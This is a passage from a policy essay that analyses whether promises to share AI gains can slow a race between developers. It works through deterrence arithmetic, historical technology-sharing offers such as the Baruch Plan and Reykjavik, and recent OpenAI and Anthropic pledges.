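Another compromise is an evaluator that sees everything but publishes only its conclusions. The rival then has to trust the evaluator instead of the pledger, which may be easier if the rival helped choose the evaluator.

### What detection and penalties must achieve together

Checking makes a pledger pay only if it would lose more by cheating than it saves. If p is the chance of detection, F is the total penalty and S is what the pledger saves by reneging, it will pay when

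p × F > S

In the earlier model of the Windfall Clause, with the prize set at 100, a winner saved 13 by refusing to pay. If the checks catch it half the time, the penalty must exceed 26. Other detection rates give these thresholds:

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 130 |
| 25% | 52 |
| 50% | 26 |
| 90% | 14.4 |
| 100% | 13 |

The penalty includes everything the pledger loses when it is caught. If a court makes it hand over the share it withheld, a loss of 13, an additional fine of just over 13 is enough when the chance of detection is 50 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the total penalty would have to exceed the whole prize, so better monitoring may be the only realistic solution.

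False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter cheating, because honest pledgers are sometimes punished too. If the checks catch half of all cheats but wrongly accuse one honest pledger in ten, honesty reduces the chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 32.5.

The same condition applies to a promise of restraint. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose secret racing is worth 13, and inspectors would catch it 90 percent of the time in a declared data centre but only 20 percent of the time in a hidden one. The cheat will use a hidden one, so the penalty has to exceed 65 instead of 14.4. A second, independent way of finding hidden sites that also worked 20 percent of the time would raise the chance of detection to 36 percent and lower the required penalty to about 36.

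Monitoring doesn't help if nobody can punish a company that cheats. Suppose METR confirmed the day after a company's victory that it had kept the share it owed its rival. If no court or government could penalize the company, it would lose nothing and save 13. If detection were 90 percent likely but there were only a one-in-ten chance that anyone could impose the penalty, the penalty would still have to exceed 144 to deter cheating.

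Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as separate from verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, looks for violations of nuclear agreements but leaves punishment mainly to states and the UN Security Council. The penalties Baker and colleagues list for breaking an AI agreement include sanctions, export controls and military attack, but all of these might fail against a state with a decisive advantage.

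During the race, by contrast, a party that catches the other cheating can start racing again, but it has to find out in time. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. In that time, a company improving its models at twice its earlier rate would make as much progress as it used to make in about five months. Checks on restraint therefore need to be continuous. Checks on payment will be most effective for instalments due before anyone has won, or when an outsider already holds a large enough deposit out of the winner's reach.

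## How past promises between states to share technology turned out

States have promised to share powerful technology before. The United States twice made such an offer to its main rival, the Soviet Union, over the atomic bomb in 1946 and over missile defence in 1986. From the 1950s, the nuclear powers supplied civilian nuclear technology to other states, and later asked them to forgo nuclear weapons in return. In 2021, rich countries promised Covid-19 vaccines to poorer ones.

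| Promise | Cost when made | How recipients judged it | Was it kept? | Did the race slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing until controls were in place | The Soviet Union rejected it | It never fell due | No |
| Missile defence, 1986 | Nothing | The Soviet leader did not believe it | It never fell due | Not because of the offer |
| Civilian nuclear technology, from 1953 | Equipment and training, year after year | Nearly all states accepted it | Largely | Perhaps among states without the bomb, but not between the superpowers |
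| Vaccine doses, 2021 | Little until delivery | Many complained of delays | Mostly, but late | There was no race to slow |

### The offer to give up the atomic bomb

In mid-1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It had about half a dozen, according to Goldschmidt, a former head of the French Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority to control atomic energy everywhere. The plan followed two earlier ones, of December 1945 and March 1946 (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

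*The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, explains that the United States would give up its weapons in stages, taking each step only after the matching stage of international control was in force. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its mines and laboratories to outsiders while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then stopped, the Soviet Union would have exposed its programme and received nothing for it.

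Soviet negotiators wanted atomic weapons abolished before international controls began. They argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to force its plan on others. They also insisted on keeping their UN veto. Baruch gave them some reason for suspicion. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he came to believe that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't".

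Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons and destroy all finished and unfinished ones within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). This shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

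Whichever side moves first has to trust the other to follow. Suppose a completed deal is worth 20 to each side, and the side that moves first loses 80 if the other then cheats. The first side should agree only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will follow.

The Soviet position softened. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. A month later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By 1949, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky was offering to let the ban on atomic weapons and the controls take effect at the same time.

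But Stalin may never have wanted a deal. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, points out that he launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, which gave him a reason to negotiate even if he expected the talks to fail. Gromyko wrote about forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up America's.

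At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption. When the commission announced a deadlock in mid-1948, the United States had about two dozen bombs. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

The offer required little of the United States at first, because it could keep building bombs throughout the talks and would not have had to give any up until other countries had accepted control. An American government that meant to keep its weapons could have made the same proposal, so the Soviet Union could learn little from it about American intentions. A larger concession, such as halting bomb production during the talks, would have been better evidence of sincerity, but it would probably still have failed, given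 what Gromyko wrote about Stalin.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Forty years later, in a conversation with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, President Ronald Reagan cited the 1946 offer as proof of American restraint. Reagan said the United States could have dictated to the whole world but had instead offered to put its weapons under international control. Gorbachev moved on to his next question without responding.

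Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. Reagan wanted to continue the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme begun in 1983 to find ways to shoot down ballistic missiles. A working shield might have given the United States a decisive advantage by allowing it to launch a nuclear attack and then block the Soviet response. Reagan acknowledged that Gorbachev had raised this fear and told him that the United States had neither the ability nor the intention to carry out such an attack.

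According to the American record of the meeting, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan proposed that both sides eliminate their ballistic missiles, so that neither could combine a shield with a missile attack. He also offered to sign a treaty immediately that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence if the technology proved feasible.

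Gorbachev said he could not take seriously Reagan's promise to share. He said the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". Handing over the products of high technology would be "a second American Revolution", he said, and that was not going to happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev said he doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

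Gorbachev's comparison with milk factories was reasonable but not conclusive. The United States would have gained little security by selling the Soviet Union a milk factory, while under Reagan's proposal it would have shared missile defence in return for the elimination of Soviet missiles. A government could sincerely refuse the sale and agree to the exchange. Still, Gorbachev's examples were evidence of what American officials and Congress would allow, whatever the president wanted. Reagan expected the technology to take less than ten years, but he would leave office in January 1989, so a successor would probably have had to hand it over.

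Gorbachev's reply suggests an easy precaution for anyone making such a promise, which is to share less important technology first. If the United States had already been selling drilling equipment to the Soviet Union, Gorbachev would have lost his best example. A developer that promises its rival a share in transformative AI will face a similar objection if it currently refuses to share even routine safety research.

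Gorbachev might not have been won over even if he had believed the promise. He said that the Soviet Union did not fear an American shield militarily and would respond without building one of its own. He said his concern was persuading his people and allies to accept deep cuts in missiles while the United States undermined the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement that limited such defences. He asked both sides to promise to stay in the treaty for ten years and to confine their research to laboratories for that period. He was asking the United States, which was ahead, to restrain itself at once, which he could observe, instead of sharing something later.

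The Americans accepted the ten years but refused to confine testing to laboratories. Their last formula, in National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), would have let each side continue the "research, development, and testing permitted by the ABM Treaty". The talks then collapsed. Garthoff, in *Reykjavik Summit*, still counts the exchanges as a breakthrough in arms control, and the two countries agreed the next year to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. That agreement relied on cuts that each side could verify and included no promise to share missile defence. The United States never built the shield Reagan wanted, so nobody found out whether it would have shared it.

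### Civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint

The nuclear powers had more success sharing technology they could spare. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to spread the civilian uses of nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made such help part of a bargain with states that renounced nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, the nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

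The nuclear powers largely kept their promise to help other states with civilian nuclear technology. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) counted more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. This help was an instalment cost, as defined earlier, because suppliers had to keep providing training, equipment and fuel. Disarmament has gone less well, and many states without nuclear weapons accuse the nuclear powers of breaking that half of the bargain.

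Stafford and Trager argue that the bargain helped limit the spread of the bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a vast increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was an important reason Egypt did not pursue nuclear weapons and Ukraine did not keep the ones it inherited from the Soviet Union.

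These numbers can't show how many states would have built the bomb without the treaty. Some states already had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and the superpowers worked against the spread of the bomb for their own reasons. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum for historians, writes that new scholarship reveals American and Soviet collusion to prevent that spread, and rejects the story that the treaty alone limited it.

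### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Some researchers think the bargain partly defeated its own purpose. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He concluded that even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) linked weapons programmes to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) help with the fuel cycle, the processes by which a country makes and reuses nuclear fuel.

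States that already want the bomb may seek out civilian help, which would produce the same pattern even if the help did nothing. Other scholars have doubted that such help does much for a weapons programme. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains responses to Fuhrmann's article, and Hymans (2011) argued that civilian cooperation may often seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

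*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) gives the most detailed figures on the sceptical side. It measures how often countries with nuclear power reactors began seeking nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. Each observation is one country in one year. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Country's position that year | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Programmes started |
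|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Having an operating reactor made no clear difference to a state's chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the annual chance was more than twice as high for states with a reactor as for states without, but that result depends on four programmes. One of them was probably Iran's, which began while work on its only power reactor had stopped. Without Iran, the result is no longer close to statistical significance.

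Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes it easier for them to build weapons. After allowing for this, Miller estimated that a reactor operating or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 40 percent. At the average rate for countries without reactors, this would raise the chance of starting a programme within 30 years from about 6 percent to about 8 percent. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. The effect of nuclear energy was not statistically significant in any of Miller's nine main models.

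Having a nuclear energy programme didn't clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the nine countries that sought a bomb while they had an energy programme, four succeeded, compared with three of the eight that sought one without. North Korea is hard to classify and is counted here as having no programme. If it is counted as having one, the success rates become 50 percent with a programme and 29 percent without. With so few cases, even that gap could be due to chance.

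Miller concedes that weapons programmes are too rare for these tests to detect small effects. The tests also do not directly contradict Fuhrmann, because Fuhrmann counted all kinds of cooperation agreements and Miller looked only at power reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor. Training and research equipment might make a bomb easier to build, while a working power industry gives a country more to lose by trying.

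Miller suggests that a nuclear power industry might restrain a country from seeking weapons because foreign suppliers and inspectors make a secret programme easier to discover, and because sanctions can cut off fuel and equipment. At the time of the study, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to a group of suppliers that required inspections. In 1978 the United States began requiring buyers of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards at all their nuclear sites, and the other suppliers followed in 1992.

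For AI, this is a reason to share things that recipients must keep coming back for, such as online access or replacement chips, rather than the knowledge needed to build advanced systems. The United States made a similar distinction in the 1970s, when it tried to stop Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan from importing equipment that could make material for bombs. It succeeded at least partly each time. But a rival state that fears the leader may refuse help that the leader can cut off.

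Watching civilian sites did not always reveal secret ones. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1990s. Iraq instead pursued uranium enrichment, largely in secret, and was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the end of its programme. Israel and North Korea also built secret reactors without using a civilian energy programme as cover.

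North Korea later accepted a smaller version of the nuclear bargain. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its production of plutonium, a material for bombs, and a consortium led by the United States was to build it power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, so the promise did delay North Korea's plutonium production. Construction of the first reactor began late, in 2002, and stopped a year later, after Washington had accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Both sides therefore had grounds for complaint. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

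The bargain in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was mainly with states that did not have the bomb. It did not stop the race between the superpowers, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for well over a decade afterward. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for sharing AI with countries outside the race than for offering the main competitor a share of the gains in return for slowing down.

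### Vaccine doses that arrived late

Sharing reactors rarely left the nuclear powers short of electricity, but during the Covid-19 pandemic governments had promised people abroad vaccines that their own citizens were also waiting for.

In 2020 the World Health Organization and its partners set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines and distribute them fairly. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. In June 2021 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, promised to share 870 million doses within a year, and to aim to deliver at least half by the end of 2021. The promises and deliveries compare as follows:

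| Date | Promise or target | Delivered by then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 1.8 billion doses pledged by rich countries | 261 million |
| End of 2021 | COVAX's 2 billion | Just under 1 billion |
| June 2022 | The G7's 870 million | More than 870 million, by the G7's own count |
| End of 2023 | COVAX's 2 billion | Nearly 2 billion |

The October figures come from the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaigners, and many of those doses were not yet due. COVAX bought doses as well as receiving donations, so donors were only partly responsible for its shortfall. Even so, COVAX took about three years instead of one to come close to its target.

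Deliveries to COVAX were delayed when vaccines were scarcest. COVAX had a contract with the Serum Institute of India, which it expected to be its largest early supplier. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government held back exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. Rich countries had ordered more doses than they needed, and much of what they gave away was surplus. UNICEF reported that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses in December 2021 alone, mainly because the doses were close to expiring.

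These governments put their own citizens first, even when the amount they had promised was small compared with what they had ordered. They were not trying to deceive anyone, and they would not have lost any military advantage by giving up the doses. A government that had just built transformative AI would feel at least as much pressure to serve its own people first.

Promising a fixed share of output could reduce this delay. A donor that promises "100 million surplus doses" can decide when it has a surplus. If it instead promises one dose in ten from every batch, it owes doses as soon as production starts, and recipients can see at once if it falls behind. A pledge to share AI could similarly reserve a fixed part of the available computing power from the first day of use.

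### How far these cases can guide a pledger

States delivered reactors and, eventually, vaccines, which they could spare. The two American offers to share a technology that might prove decisive failed to persuade the Soviet Union. The United States gave up nothing in advance to make either offer credible, and it would have been bound only after the Soviet Union had agreed to terms it disliked. Suppliers in the nuclear bargain also kept benefiting from sharing, because recipients that felt cheated could have started weapons programmes. Similarly, in Stafford and Trager's model, a leader keeps sharing because the laggard could resume racing.

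The evidence for this pattern is thin because it consists of only two offers, both of which failed. If such offers persuaded rivals half the time, two would still both fail a quarter of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78 percent. Even that calculation assumes the cases are independent, but they involved the same two countries, and Reagan cited the first offer while making the second.

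The four cases also differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a cause. Civilian reactors were less threatening than atomic bombs, but their suppliers also made real sacrifices, dealt mostly with states that were not their main rivals, and had inspectors to check on the recipients. Any of these differences might explain why the promise to share reactors did better.

The selection of cases may also be biased toward famous ones. Historians write about the Baruch Plan partly because a dangerous arms race followed it. They pay less attention to quiet agreements that worked and to offers that collapsed before becoming public.

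A less famous promise provides evidence that these four do not, because it came due after the country that made it had won. In 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that the United States and Britain would continue full collaboration on atomic energy after the defeat of Japan. In 1946, when the war was over and the United States had the bomb, Congress passed a law that largely ended the sharing. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement, which the two leaders had kept secret. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and the two countries resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958.

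Britain was an ally that had contributed scientists to the American project, so a rival would have had even less reason to expect a share. The promise failed partly because the legislators who broke it didn't know about it. They would have known if Roosevelt had put it in a public treaty, though they might still have broken it.

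## Assessing the pledges AI companies and governments have made

AI companies and their founders have pledged shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the public, and both China and the United States have offered AI technology to other countries. There is no sign that any rival slowed down because of these promises, although Anthropic's training delay is too recent to judge.

| Promise or action | Who benefits | Cost when made | Who can undo it | What outsiders can check |
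|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project, 2018 | A competitor ahead of OpenAI | None | OpenAI | Very little |
| OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit | Less appeal to investors | OpenAI, which removed it in 2025 | The first investors' cap |
| The OpenAI Foundation's shares, 2025 | Health research, AI safety and other causes | 26% of the company | The foundation's board | Yearly tax filings |
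| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 2026 | The public, in ways not yet decided | 5% of the company, still under its control | Anthropic | The number of shares |
| Anthropic's co-founders' pledges, 2026 | Causes they will choose | None | Each founder | Some gifts and share sales |
| Elon Musk's promise of SpaceX shares, 2026 | American children | None | Musk | Whether the shares arrive |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Anyone at risk from AI | At least six weeks | Nobody, once the time has passed | The start date, with inside access |
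| China's offers, from 2025 | Mainly developing countries | Varies | China, except for models already released | Released models |
| The American AI Exports Program, 2025 | Friendly countries that buy | Little, since these are sales | The US government | Contracts and export licences |

### OpenAI's promise to help a safer competitor

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence could become a race with too little time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause as a way of helping others with safety instead of racing them.

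The earlier calculations assume that the pledger pays if it wins, but OpenAI promised to help only if it was losing. Its promise therefore didn't change how much a company behind it stood to gain from winning. A company ahead of OpenAI might have taken more care, because it would no longer have had to cut safety to keep its lead. In the 2013 model's example, where the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, a leader certain that the laggard would stop competing could choose full safety instead of a safety level of 0.4.

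The laggard would then be tempted to break its word, because it could expect about 0.8 from overtaking such a careful leader and only 0.5 from letting it win. Little except its reputation would have stopped OpenAI from doing so. The charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a competitor was close enough to success, and safe enough, to deserve its help.

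New competitors kept appearing while the promise was in effect. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, and Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI. Nobody can say how fast these companies would have moved without the clause, but none of them appears to have relied on it.

OpenAI has not announced that any project has met its condition. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) thought in June that OpenAI was losing its early lead with customers to Google and Anthropic, but a company can lead in sales without being within two years of artificial general intelligence.

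In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. In June OpenAI's website still carried the 2018 charter with its promise to step aside, so the promise may not have formally ended. This uncertainty shows how little a competitor could have relied on the promise.

OpenAI's new principles promise "universal prosperity", according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. On the race to build artificial general intelligence, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the technology has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share it so widely that nobody holds the ring. Sharing might reassure competitors if it included the most powerful systems, but Altman did not promise that.

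### The cap on returns and what replaced it

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the controlling nonprofit would get anything above the limit. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the cap as a way to share the benefits and to remove any incentive for OpenAI "to attempt to capture value without bound" by deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

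The cap was therefore meant to slow OpenAI itself. It was also loose, because an investor who put in $1 billion could make $100 billion before reaching it.

OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) said the change simplified the company's structure and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The change also satisfied investors. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept the old structure, which supports the earlier objection that investors will avoid a company that has promised away its profits.

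All shareholders now own the same kind of stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the company at the time of the change, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Whether the nonprofit gained from this exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps had let investors take the first $1 trillion of the company's value and left everything above that to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would then have received:

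| Value of OpenAI | Under the cap | With 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these figures, the nonprofit does better with shares than under the old cap until the company is worth about $1.35 trillion, and worse after that. A pledge meant to slow a race has to share very large gains, and the old cap would have given away the most when gains were very large. A warrant will give the foundation more shares if their price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but *Our structure* describes the amount only as "significant".

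The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objected to OpenAI's restructuring because the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year before the change. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that they secured safety commitments, including a veto for the nonprofit over new models, but that doubts remain about how well these will work and whether the deal was fair.

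Musk, an early donor, sued to undo the conversion. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The dismissal left open whether a donor or a competitor could have held OpenAI to its original promises. An outsider given the right to enforce a similar cap, as suggested earlier for the Windfall Clause, would have to act quickly.

The foundation could defend its own share by replacing the company's directors, which it can do at any time. But after the restructuring the same people sat on both boards, except for one foundation director who only observed the company's meetings. OpenAI said that a second foundation director would leave the company's board within a year.

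OpenAI's foundation held $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, which made it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million that year, or 0.02 percent of those assets. But it started the year with only $14 million, and its new wealth is in a company that has not yet sold shares to the public.

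The OpenAI Foundation has since increased its giving. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out hundreds of millions of dollars. American law requires private foundations to distribute at least 5 percent of their endowment each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not classed as a private foundation.

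### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may contribute another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. Anthropic sold shares to the public a month later. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund had received 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November.

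The further contributions could make the fund much larger, but the board can decline to add any shares. If Anthropic's value grew tenfold, the fund could reach 15 percent of the company with each 50 percent step measured from the one before, or 41 percent with every step measured from the original baseline. Either way, if the board made the contributions, the public's stake would grow with the company, as it would under the Windfall Clause.

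Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company. Anthropic says this structure makes it easier to switch between kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. The accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf confirms that an ordinary charity could not make some payments to individuals. But the structure also means that Anthropic still controls the shares it moved into the fund. An irrevocable trust with outside trustees would have been stronger evidence that Anthropic will pay.

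*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Mittendorf describing the announcement as "an intention to do things in the future". The AI researcher Gary Marcus accuses Anthropic of courting public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but wanted to see what the fund would do. Anthropic has promised more details about its governance but announced no timetable for payments.

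The company's unusual voting rules provide some protection. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before going public, most of the board is chosen by a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders control the vote for the other three. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic has not named any beneficiary who could sue if the fund paid nothing.

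### Founders' pledges and proposals for public ownership

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy. The pledged shares are worth $112 billion in total at the public offering price. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has explained the pledge as a response to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom.

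Fulfilling the pledge would barely reduce the founders' power. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder who keeps just 2 percent of the shares they held at the offering can still help direct the special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. The pledge would share benefits without sharing power, so it would do little to reassure a competitor worried about who will control advanced AI.

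Anthropic's employees have gone further. About half take part in a programme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge to charity. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged $23 billion in shares and that the company will add about $53 billion. Many of them can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the money may then sit for years in funds with no deadline for passing it on.

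OpenAI's newer proposals involve governments. In April 2026 it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to the public. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was considering giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Such a stake might do more to speed up the race than to slow it, because the government would profit when OpenAI did well and might be less willing to impose costly safety rules on it.

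Musk promised in October to give one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Nothing obliges him to keep this promise, but it would be the easiest of all these promises to check because he named the amount, the recipients and the year.

### Whether these pledges were meant to slow anyone

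All the company pledges that still clearly stand are made to the public. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, a gift of 5 to outsiders would reduce a rival's spending only from 25 to 24.98. Anthropic's fund would do almost nothing to slow competitors, but Anthropic has not presented it as a way to do that. Its announcement is about lost jobs and finding new ways to give.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to want public goodwill. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, places the pledge in the context of increasingly negative reactions to AI. Wanting goodwill doesn't make the money less useful to recipients, but it gives a company that intends to race a good reason to make the same pledge. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if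 it doesn't.

OpenAI's earlier promises are the only ones that a company said were meant partly to reduce racing. OpenAI has since removed its profit cap and left its offer to help a competitor out of its latest principles. A company that revived the idea by paying competitors directly would also have to consider antitrust law, which may be another reason the newer pledges all direct gains to the public.

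### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

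Rivals can see Anthropic take this loss before it wins the race. Gan's model, in which a year's head start multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5, gives a rough estimate of the loss. If Anthropic lost all six weeks in an even race against one competitor, its chance of winning would fall from 50 to about 47 percent. On a prize of 100, that is an expected loss of 2.6, about the same as it would expect to lose by giving the public 5 percent of the prize if it won.

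The delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median of two to three days. This may be partly because Anthropic's other research continues, as does everyone else's.

The delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed, but weaker evidence of why. A company whose chips or data weren't ready could announce the same six-week delay without losing any time. Evaluators with inside access could check whether Anthropic had been ready to start. Even if it had been, a delay for safety would show little about whether Anthropic would share its gains with a competitor.

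Amodei hopes to influence rivals in a different way, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is his own account, and the practices that spread this way may be the cheaper ones. But competition for staff could influence companies that no gain-sharing pledge has so far.

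Amodei also wants laws that limit the speed of AI development. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down alone, beyond letting evaluators in. The delay shows that Anthropic will slow down a little on its own, and Amodei presents the delay as a first step towards rules that would cover everyone.

### How well companies have kept earlier commitments

How well companies have kept past safety promises gives some idea of how much a rival should rely on new ones. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent.

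The companies scored 17 percent on average for protecting their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores partly measure openness, since a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would get no credit. A rival deciding whether to trust a promise would also find it hard to judge measures that a company hasn't published.

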